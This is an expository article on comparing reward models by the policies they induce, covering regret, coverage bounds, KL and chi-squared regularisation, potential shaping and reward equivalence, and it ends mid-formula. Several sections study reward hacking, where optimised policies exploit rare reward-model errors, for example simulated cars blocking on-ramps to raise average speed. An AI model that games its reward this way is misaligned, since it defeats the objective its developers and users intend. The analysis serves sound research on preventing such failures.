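# Measuring the difference between reward models by the policies they induce

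## What is a reward model, and how does it induce a policy?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. The scores come from a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the program might do, with higher numbers for better actions. For a game like chess, someone can write the reward function down. Nobody knows how to write one for helpful answers to medical questions, so developers fit one to data, usually with a neural network, and the result is called a reward model. An optimiser then uses the scores to produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

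Two reward models for the same task will nearly always score some things differently. How much this matters depends on how the difference affects the policy an optimiser produces. Explaining that effect requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

### Learning a reward model from comparisons

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the data behind reward models into expert demonstrations, descriptions of a goal, and preferences between two attempts. Preferences are the most common kind for language models, because picking the better of two answers is much less work than writing an exemplary one.

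An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

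If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.13 when the preferred response is ahead by 2 and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual reward model as a language model that reads the prompt and response together and outputs a single number through a small extra layer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for much of the later work, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model.

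The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the fit. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores, and two reward models can assign quite different scores but still rank everything the same way.

Bradley-Terry is also an assumption about how people judge, and it may be a poor one. Yu and colleagues list several alternatives, including one in which annotators judge an attempt by how far it fell short of the best available course of action rather than by the reward collected along the way.

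### Policies, return and regret

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a starting distribution over states, and the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores each transition from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities describe how fast the room warms or cools, which the thermostat can't change.

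Rewards arrive step after step, so they have to be added up. The return of one run is the discounted sum

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Runs vary by chance, so a policy $\pi$ gets its score from the average: $J(\pi)$, the expected return over the runs that the policy produces. An optimal policy is one with the highest $J$. There may be several.

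With $\gamma = 0.9$ and reward counted at the end of each step, a thermostat that always keeps the room in the band earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that lets the room drift out on every second step earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26. The difference, 4.74, is the regret of using the second policy instead of the first. In general, regret is the return lost by using one policy instead of a better one, measured under the reward function taken as correct. That function is called the ground-truth reward, though in experiments it is often another, larger model used as a substitute for human judgement.

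### Why expected return is linear in the reward

There is a more useful way to get the same numbers. For a given policy, add up the discounted probability of each transition over time:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s')$$

These are the policy's visit frequencies (the literature also says "occupancy measure" or "visit counts"). They depend on the policy and on the environment, but not on the reward. Expected return is then just each transition's frequency times its reward, summed:

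$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\, R(s,a,s')$$

The sloppy thermostat spends 5.26 of its discounted time inside the band and 4.74 outside it. Suppose the designer changes the reward to +1 inside and −1 outside. The sloppy thermostat's return becomes 5.26 − 4.74, or about 0.53. The good thermostat still gets 10, so the regret has doubled to 9.47, although neither thermostat behaves differently. A raw figure for regret therefore means little. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on distances between reward functions, expresses regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst achievable $J$. If some policy never gets the room into the band, that gap is 10 under the old reward and 20 under the new one, and the sloppy thermostat's regret is 47% of the gap under both.

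The formula is linear in $R$ once the frequencies are fixed, and a good deal follows from that. For two reward functions and one policy, the difference in expected return is the difference in rewards weighted by $\eta^\pi$:

$$J_1(\pi) - J_2(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,\bigl(R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')\bigr)$$

A disagreement between two reward models affects a policy's return only if the policy makes the transitions they disagree about. Even a small disagreement can add up to a large difference in return if the policy makes those transitions often.

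Linearity also lets us describe the problem geometrically. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that, with finitely many states and actions, the frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. A reward function defines a direction, and finding an optimal policy means going as far as possible in that direction within the polytope, which is a linear programming problem.

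The linearity holds for a fixed policy, though. Change the reward, let the optimiser respond, and the frequencies change as well.

### Answering a prompt as the one-step case

Most current work on reward models concerns language models, where the setting is simpler. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The response doesn't determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset, so an episode ends after one step and there is nothing to discount. Expected return shrinks to the average score of the responses that the policy gives:

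$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The visit frequency of a prompt-response pair is then the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives that response to it. Lambert notes that this setup is standard but not the only one; a conversation over many turns is closer to the general case with several steps.

### From reward to policy

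There are several routes from a reward function to a policy, and four of them cover most of the research on comparing reward models.

- Exact optimisation finds a policy with the highest $J$, which is practical only in environments small enough to solve completely.
- KL-regularised optimisation maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training.
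- Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights.
- A finite run of policy gradient samples responses, scores them, shifts the network's parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more likely, and stops after a set amount of training.

The penalty in KL-regularised optimisation needs a word more. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the reference policy did. It is zero when the two policies agree. In the form given in *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of such training without doing it, the optimiser maximises

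$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy to increase the reward. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which is an exponential reweighting of the reference policy.

These routes can produce quite different policies from the same reward model. Exact optimisation puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however odd. Best-of-n can't return anything that the reference policy never produces. A finite run may not reach an optimum at all, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) builds its definitions around that possibility. It uses "optimising" to mean a search that tends to move towards higher reward, without assuming that the search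 finds even a local optimum.

The induced policy also depends on how strongly the reward is optimised. Karwowski and colleagues took small artificial environments (grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes), drew a true reward and a set of imperfect proxies for it, and optimised each proxy at a range of strengths. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the optimisation got stronger. In those cases, whether the proxy leads to good behaviour depends on how strongly one optimises it.

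Even with a perfect optimiser, the policy a reward function induces depends on the environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the same reward function sends the agent to C, the state the user likes least.

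Except under exact optimisation, the policy a reward model induces also depends on the starting policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards in policy gradient training, uses four language models as starting points. It also rescales the rewards within each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, since otherwise a reward model that outputs larger numbers would change the policy more just because of its scale.

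The policy that a reward model induces is undefined until we specify the optimisation method and its settings, the environment and the starting policy. Even then, the policy may not be unique, because exact optimisation can have ties and two policy gradient runs with different random seeds will usually produce slightly different policies.

### Two families of measure

Many proposed distances between reward functions are pseudometrics. A pseudometric $d$ assigns every pair of reward functions a nonnegative number, with $d(R,R) = 0$, $d(R_1,R_2) = d(R_2,R_1)$, and the triangle inequality $d(R_1,R_3) \le d(R_1,R_2) + d(R_2,R_3)$. A metric also requires that only identical objects be at distance zero, which is too strict for rewards. The two thermostat rewards above, 1 or 0 and +1 or −1, are different functions, but they rank every policy in the same order, so a sensible distance between them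 would be zero. Gleave and colleagues point out a practical use for the triangle inequality. If the ground-truth reward is hard to evaluate, one can build a proxy that is easier to evaluate, within distance $\varepsilon$ of the ground truth, and compare every candidate with the proxy. Each candidate's distance from the ground truth is then at most its distance from the proxy plus $\varepsilon$.

One family of distance measures compares two reward models' scores on a fixed set of inputs. These measures of prediction disagreement include how far apart the scores are, how well they correlate, and how often the models rank a pair of responses in opposite order. When human labels exist, a closely related measure is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. All of these measures take little compute because they don't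 require training a policy.

The other family of measures compares the induced policies, either by how far apart their probabilities are or by how much return is lost by following one reward model when the other is right. These can give different results, since two policies may act quite differently and get the same return. Both are closer to what a developer cares about, but they also depend on everything that affects the induced policy. Yu and colleagues warn that results from trained policies are sensitive to the optimisation algorithm and to chance in the environment, which makes it hard to attribute a bad result to the reward model.

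The family that needs less compute may not be a good substitute for the one that needs more, because an optimised policy concentrates on responses with high scores. The reward model then scores a different mix of inputs from the one it was trained on. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) bases its analysis on this shift.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model to judge outputs and supply rewards. In one, the model gives only a verdict, and in the other, it reasons first. The reasoning judges did better on static tests, but the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched training setups. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points on an Elo scale like the one used for chess players. The ratings come from another learned model, not from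 people, and only five of the eight gaps are clearly above zero after accounting for uncertainty in the match results.

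## Why can reward models that agree on almost every input lead to different behaviour?

If a reward model scores one bad response far too high, a policy optimised against it may end up choosing that response, even if the model scores nearly everything else correctly. Measures of prediction disagreement average over many inputs, so one rare mistake barely changes them. Two reward models can therefore differ very little on these measures and still lead to very different behaviour.

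### Three prediction measures

All three measures average over a distribution of inputs, which we'll call the coverage distribution. For language models, it is usually a set of prompts with responses drawn from the reference policy.

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between a reward model $\hat r$ and the ground truth $r$:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[(\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\bigr]$$

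Correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when one set is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other. Ranking accuracy is how often the reward model orders two different responses, drawn for the same prompt, as the ground truth does.

Measuring a reward model's mean squared error requires ground-truth reward values, which developers rarely have. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) points out that preference labels are enough to estimate ranking accuracy but usually don't let anyone observe mean squared error directly.

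### One prompt and four responses

Suppose one prompt has four possible responses. R1 is the ground truth, and R2 and R3 are reward models a developer might use in its place.

| Response | Reference probability | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| b | 0.30 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| c | 0.19 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| d | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

R2 adds 10 to every score. R3 scores a, b and c correctly but gives the highest score to d, the worst response. Perhaps d is a fluent answer that cites a nonexistent study.

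| Compared with R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 100 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.88 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 96.8% |
| Top response | c | d |
| Regret under exact optimisation | 0 | 3 |

R3's squared error is 16 on d and zero elsewhere. Since d has a probability of 1%, the mean squared error is 0.16. Two independent draws from the reference policy differ 62.4% of the time, and exactly one of them is d 1.98% of the time. R3 misranks all the pairs in which exactly one draw is d and no others. These are 3.2% of the pairs that differ, so its ranking accuracy is 96.8%.

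Scores range from 0 to 3, so a regret of 3 is the worst possible. The reference policy averages 1.67 without any training, so a developer who fully optimises R3 ends up with a lower score than if they had not trained the model.

By mean squared error, R2 is 625 times worse than R3, but it does no harm because the extra 10 cancels whenever an optimiser compares two responses. Skalse and colleagues note that the distance between two reward functions can also be tiny when they disagree about everything. For example, the mean squared error between 0.01 × R1 and −0.01 × R1 is about 0.0014, but they rank every pair of responses in opposite order.

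R2 scores higher than R3 on correlation and ranking accuracy, but a developer who saw only R3's ranking accuracy of 96.8% would probably be pleased with it. That figure also depends on the coverage distribution. If all four responses were equally likely, R3's ranking accuracy would be 50%, its correlation with R1 would be −0.2 and its mean squared error would be 4.

### Optimisation changes the distribution

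The optimiser changes the coverage distribution even when no one intends it to. To correct for this, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, which suggests that the shift harms performance in ordinary training.

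Under KL regularisation, the optimised policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* therefore treats evaluation of this policy as a prediction problem on the reference distribution with exponential weights. If we optimise R3 with $\beta = 1$, the probability of d rises from 1% to 6.9%, and R3's mean squared error on the new policy's responses is 1.1. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability of d is 74% and the error is 11.8. R3 is the same in both cases, but the error is larger in the second because the policy produces d, the only response R3 gets wrong, more often.

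The direction of the mistake also matters. If R3 had scored d at −4, its mean squared error would still be 0.16, but the optimiser would avoid d and the regret would be zero.

### When a low error guarantees low regret

A small prediction error is enough under some conditions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove one such result in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, for the policy that always gives the top-scoring response. They first centre the scores by subtracting from each reward function its average for that prompt under the reference policy. This makes R1 and R2 identical. Let $\gamma^2$ be the mean squared error between the centred scores (in this subsection $\gamma$ is not the discount factor).

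They also need a measure of coverage. For each prompt, take the rarest response that any reward model in the class under consideration could put on top, and divide 1 by its reference probability. $C$ is the average of this over prompts. If the class contains the ground truth, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, then every reward model in the class satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{C-1}\;\gamma$$

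The proof is short, and R3 shows each step. Write $\bar r$ and $\hat r$ for the centred ground truth and the centred reward model. The regret of choosing d when c is best splits into three parts:

$$\bar r(c) - \bar r(d) = [\bar r(c) - \hat r(c)] + [\hat r(c) - \hat r(d)] + [\hat r(d) - \bar r(d)]$$

For R3, this gives 3 = 0.04 − 1 + 3.96. The middle term can't be positive, because the policy picked d for having the highest learned score, so the regret is at most the sum of the errors on the two responses.

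Centred errors average zero under the reference policy, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error on a single response of probability $p$ to $\gamma\sqrt{1/p - 1}$. For d, this limit is 0.398 × 9.95 = 3.96, which equals R3's error on d. Replacing both errors with the largest possible one gives the factor of 2, and applying the inequality again handles the average over prompts.

For R2 the bound is zero, which is correct. For R3 it is about 7.9, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 3 here. For this one prompt, we can calculate an exact error threshold instead. To displace c from the top, a reward model must raise d by at least 3 relative to c, or make a smaller mistake on a more common response. The smallest centred squared error that can do this is about 0.085, so any reward model with a lower error ranks c first and has zero regret. R3's error is 0.158, which is above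 the threshold.

Once the reference policy is fixed and gives every response some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But no single error threshold is safe for every reference policy. For any positive error $\varepsilon$, we can give d a probability $p$ below $\varepsilon/16$ and move the rest of its probability to a. R3's mean squared error is then $16p$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, but its regret is still 3. If $p$ is one in a million, the mean squared error is 0.000016 and the ranking accuracy is above 99.999%.

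Language models are close to this bad case. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has probability about $10^{-30}$. If such a response could receive the highest reward, the bound multiplies $\gamma$ by about $2 \times 10^{15}$. The theorem still holds, but nobody can train a reward model accurately enough for the bound to be useful.

Tang and colleagues prove a related bound for any policy with finite coverage, including one that is only partly optimised. The gap between a policy's score from the reward model and its true score is at most the root mean squared error times a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the root mean square, over the reward model's training data, of the ratio of each input's probability under the policy to its probability in that data.

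A policy that always answers d has a coefficient of 10, so the bound is 10 × 0.4 = 4, which equals the actual gap. (The lemma assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but dividing all the scores by 4 scales the bound and the gap equally.) For a policy that always answers c, the bound is 0.92 and the actual gap is zero. The coefficient is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, so a reward model trained on one kind of prompt and used on another has a weaker guarantee even before training changes the policy.

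### A more cautious optimiser

R3's regret of 3 depends on the optimiser as well as on R3, because the optimiser picks whichever response R3 scores highest. Lee and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic rule, which subtracts $\gamma\sqrt{1/p-1}$ from each response's learned score before choosing. With one prompt, this lowers c's score from 3 to 2.18 and d's from 4 to 0.04, so the rule picks c and R3's regret falls to zero.

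The guarantee for this rule depends on how well the reference policy covers the best response, and rare bad responses no longer matter. In the example, the guarantee limits regret to 1.64. But one has to know $\gamma$, and Lee and colleagues concede that a usable estimate may be hard to get.

Other work on offline training reaches a similar conclusion. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), its guarantees hold only if the data cover every policy it might learn, while a variant with a stronger penalty needs data that cover only the good policy it is meant to match.

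*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) considers methods that sample responses and choose among them. The reward these methods can reach depends on how well the base model covers good responses and on the reward model's mean squared error, however much computation they use. Best-of-n can do as well as any of them if coverage is very good and n is well chosen. With R3, the expected true score rises to 2.6 at n = 10 but drops to 1.1 at n = 100, where the 100 responses include d 63% of the time.

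### What KL regularisation changes

Regularisation reduces the damage by limiting how far the policy moves. Optimising R3 with $\beta = 1$ raises the expected true score from 1.67 before training to 2.17. Optimising R1 with the same penalty would give 2.33, so the error in R3 lowers the expected true score by 0.16. With R3 and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score is 0.78, and it approaches zero as $\beta$ does.

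*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how poorly the policy from one reward model can cover the policy from another. The bound is the square of the average of $e^{|r - \hat r - b|/\beta}$, where $b$ is the constant that minimises the result. The average is over responses from the ground truth's policy, which seldom gives d. At $\beta = 1$ the bound for R3 is about 1.15, where 1 would mean identical policies. R3's policy therefore still gives the good responses nearly as often as it should, but the bound doesn't limit how often it gives bad ones.

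Whether a KL penalty is enough in general depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any limit $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy can score very high without earning more true reward than the reference policy.

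The construction moves a probability of $c/t$ onto responses that score above $t$, which raises the average score by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is about $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which those responses become more likely. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. For example, if the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, putting a probability of 0.00001 on scores above a million raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as $t$, so the KL divergence stays near $c$.

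When the tails are light, however, a bounded KL divergence limits the gain in score. If the error and the true reward are also independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it.

A different penalty allows a guarantee based on correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reward model whose correlation with the truth under the reference policy is $\rho > 0$. For every policy that stays within what the reference policy can produce,

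$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ and $\hat J$ are the expected returns under the true reward and the reward model, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of their scores under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is one less than the average ratio of an input's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, where the average is over the inputs the new policy visits.

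For R3, the formula guarantees a true score of at least 2.2 for the policy that always answers c, which beats the reference policy's 1.67, but only at least −0.1 for the policy that always answers d. The chi-squared divergence is 4.3 for the first policy and 99 for the second, whereas the KL divergences are 1.7 and 4.6. KL divergence penalises a policy that always gives a very rare response much less than chi-squared divergence does.

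When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, it also matters whether the penalty applies to its actions or to how often it visits each state. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments simulates insulin dosing, with a reward model that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise divergence in visit frequencies. For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, the two penalties are the same.

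### Do worst cases tell us about typical ones?

R3 is a contrived reward model whose only mistake, on the rarest response, is large enough to rank the worst response highest. The theorems show that this can happen even when the error is low, but not how often it does.

When there are many possible responses, a reward model can be right about almost all of them and still be likely to score a bad one highest. Suppose there are 10,000 rare bad responses, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of scoring above every good response. On average, the reward model correctly scores 99.9% of them below the best good response, but at least one almost certainly scores above it. An exact optimiser would find such a response. A weaker optimiser might not, and real training is much weaker than exact optimisation.

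Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and a language model. In all five, the imperfect reward correlated with the true one on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising it without regularisation lowered the true reward. In traffic control, for instance, the imperfect reward was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely.

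For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The score it gave fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without regularisation, and rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty. The gap between the penalties is smaller than the spread across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for preferring chi-squared here. We also can't estimate how common the problem is from these settings, because three of them come from earlier work that studied them as examples of reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues used artificial environments that were not picked that way, and the true return rose and then fell in about a fifth of their experiments.

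Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences that the larger model scored highest. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain. But these were small models, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

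More test data from the reference policy won't necessarily reveal that a reward model disagrees on a rare response. In the example, a sample of 100 responses misses d 37% of the time. If d had a probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and in those samples R3 would get a perfect result on every measure.

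## When do two reward functions count as the same?

An optimiser that only compares responses behaves identically under R1 and R2, although every score differs by 10. A useful distance between reward functions should therefore be zero for some pairs whose scores differ widely, but which pairs depends on how the scores are used. For example, a developer who blocks every response that scores below 2 would block a and d under R1 but nothing under R2.

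There are several standards of sameness, and each one allows certain changes to a reward function.

| Two reward functions count as the same if they have | Changes allowed |
|---|---|
| identical values | none |
| the same ordering of policies under all transition dynamics | potential shaping, positive scaling |
| the same ordering of policies in one environment | potential shaping, positive scaling, redistribution over next states |
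| the same optimal policies under all transition dynamics | at least potential shaping and positive scaling |
| the same optimal policies in one environment | anything that leaves the set of best actions in each state unchanged |

The ordering of policies is the ranking of all policies by expected return. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The table runs only roughly from strict to loose, because two reward functions can order policies alike in one environment but have different optimal policies in another, and they can also share optimal policies in every environment but order the remaining policies differently.

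### Potential shaping

Designers sometimes add hints to a reward function so that an agent learns faster. Suppose a robot must travel from A through B to a distant goal, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step from A to B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot can walk back and forth between A and B forever and collect a discounted reward of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26 without ever reaching the goal.

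Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints without this problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If A has potential 0 and B has potential 1, the step from A to B adds 0.9 to the reward. The step back subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9 because it comes one step later, so the robot gains no extra reward by going back and forth.

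The same cancellation happens along every trajectory. Over the first $n$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between appears twice, with the same discount and opposite signs, so it cancels. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount. The expected return of every policy falls by the average potential of the starting states, so the differences between policies stay the same. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

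Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. The two thermostat rewards, 1 or 0 and +1 or −1, therefore rank policies the same way. Doubling the first gives 2 or 0, and shaping with a potential of 10 in every state then subtracts 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where no further reward arrives. Without that condition, adding 1 to the reward for every step in a maze would count as shaping, even though it gives the agent a reason to stay inside. In the one-step case of a language model answering a prompt, shaping shifts the scores of all responses to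 that prompt by the same amount, which may differ between prompts.

### Redistribution over next states

A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the next state $s'$. An agent chooses its action but not the next state, so in a fixed environment only the average reward over next states affects its expected return.

Suppose a thermostat in a cold room decides once whether to switch on a heater, which warms the room 80% of the time. One reward function gives 1 if the room warms up and 0 if it stays cold, so switching the heater on has an expected reward of 0.8. Another gives 0 if the heater works and 4 if it fails, which also averages 0.8. Leaving the heater off gives 0 under both. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both functions, even though they reward opposite outcomes of switching the heater on.

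Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. It allows any change that preserves

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R(s,a,s')]$$

for every state and action, where $\tau(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states. It also allows arbitrary rewards for impossible transitions, since these have no effect on the average. Unlike potential shaping, it depends on the transition probabilities.

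### When do two rewards order policies alike?

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other through a combination of potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. The result applies to a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable.

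One direction of the equivalence is easy to show. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, redistribution leaves returns unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive number, so none of the three changes how policies are ranked.

The converse holds because expected return is linear in a policy's visit frequencies. Adding a vector orthogonal to the polytope of visit frequencies to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, and these changes are exactly the combinations of shaping and redistribution. Once we remove them, two reward functions rank all points of the polytope the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

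With two states and two actions, there are eight possible transitions, so a reward function consists of eight numbers. Redistribution accounts for four of these eight dimensions, since only the average reward matters for each state and action. Shaping accounts for two more, one for each state's potential. The ordering of policies depends only on the reward function's direction within the remaining two dimensions, because scale doesn't matter.

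For one prompt, the theorem means that two sets of scores order policies the same way only if one is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other. Ranking the responses the same way isn't enough. Let R4 give the four responses scores of 1, 2, 9 and 0, which differ from R1's scores only for c.

| Policy | R1 | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always b | 2 | 2 |
| c half the time, d half the time | 1.5 | 4.5 |

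R4 has a ranking accuracy of 100% against R1 on any distribution of responses, but it reverses the order of these two policies. This matters when the optimiser stops before reaching an optimum, because the choice may then be between mixed policies such as these. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest preserving the whole ordering in practice.

The same ordering doesn't guarantee the same induced policy either. R1 and 2 × R1 order all policies alike, but under KL regularisation with $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy chooses c 52% of the time with R1 and 79% of the time with 2 × R1. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Skalse and Abate find that scale also matters for policies that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness. Two reward functions induce the same such policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.

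### Rewards that never oppose each other

A weaker standard would allow a reward model to rate some policies equally when the true reward function does not, as long as it never rates a worse policy higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. As Skalse and Abate summarise its main result, when all policies count, an unhackable pair must either order the policies alike or include a trivial reward function, one that gives every policy the same return.

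Because return is linear, two nontrivial reward functions that point in even slightly different directions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Taking a small step in some third direction from a policy inside the polytope raises one return and lowers the other.

Suppose a reward model matches R1 except that it scores c at 3.01. A policy that answers c with probability 0.6655 and d otherwise has an expected score of 1.997 under R1 and 2.003 under the model. Always answering b scores 2 under both. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But a developer who chose the wrong policy would lose less than 0.004 in expected score.

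Unhackability over all policies is thus too strict as a practical test of a reward model, because nearly every learned reward will fail it. The result also depends on including mixed policies. If only the four policies that always give the same response were available, R1 and R4 would never rank two policies in opposite orders. To tell a harmless failure from a serious one, we need to know how much return could be lost, which is why distances such as EPIC and STARC build on these equivalence classes.

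### When do two rewards share their optimal policies?

A developer who can optimise exactly needs only the best policies to match. The allowed changes are then much wider, and Skalse and Abate describe all of them with one condition. $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ if and only if there is some function $\psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')] \le \psi(s)$$

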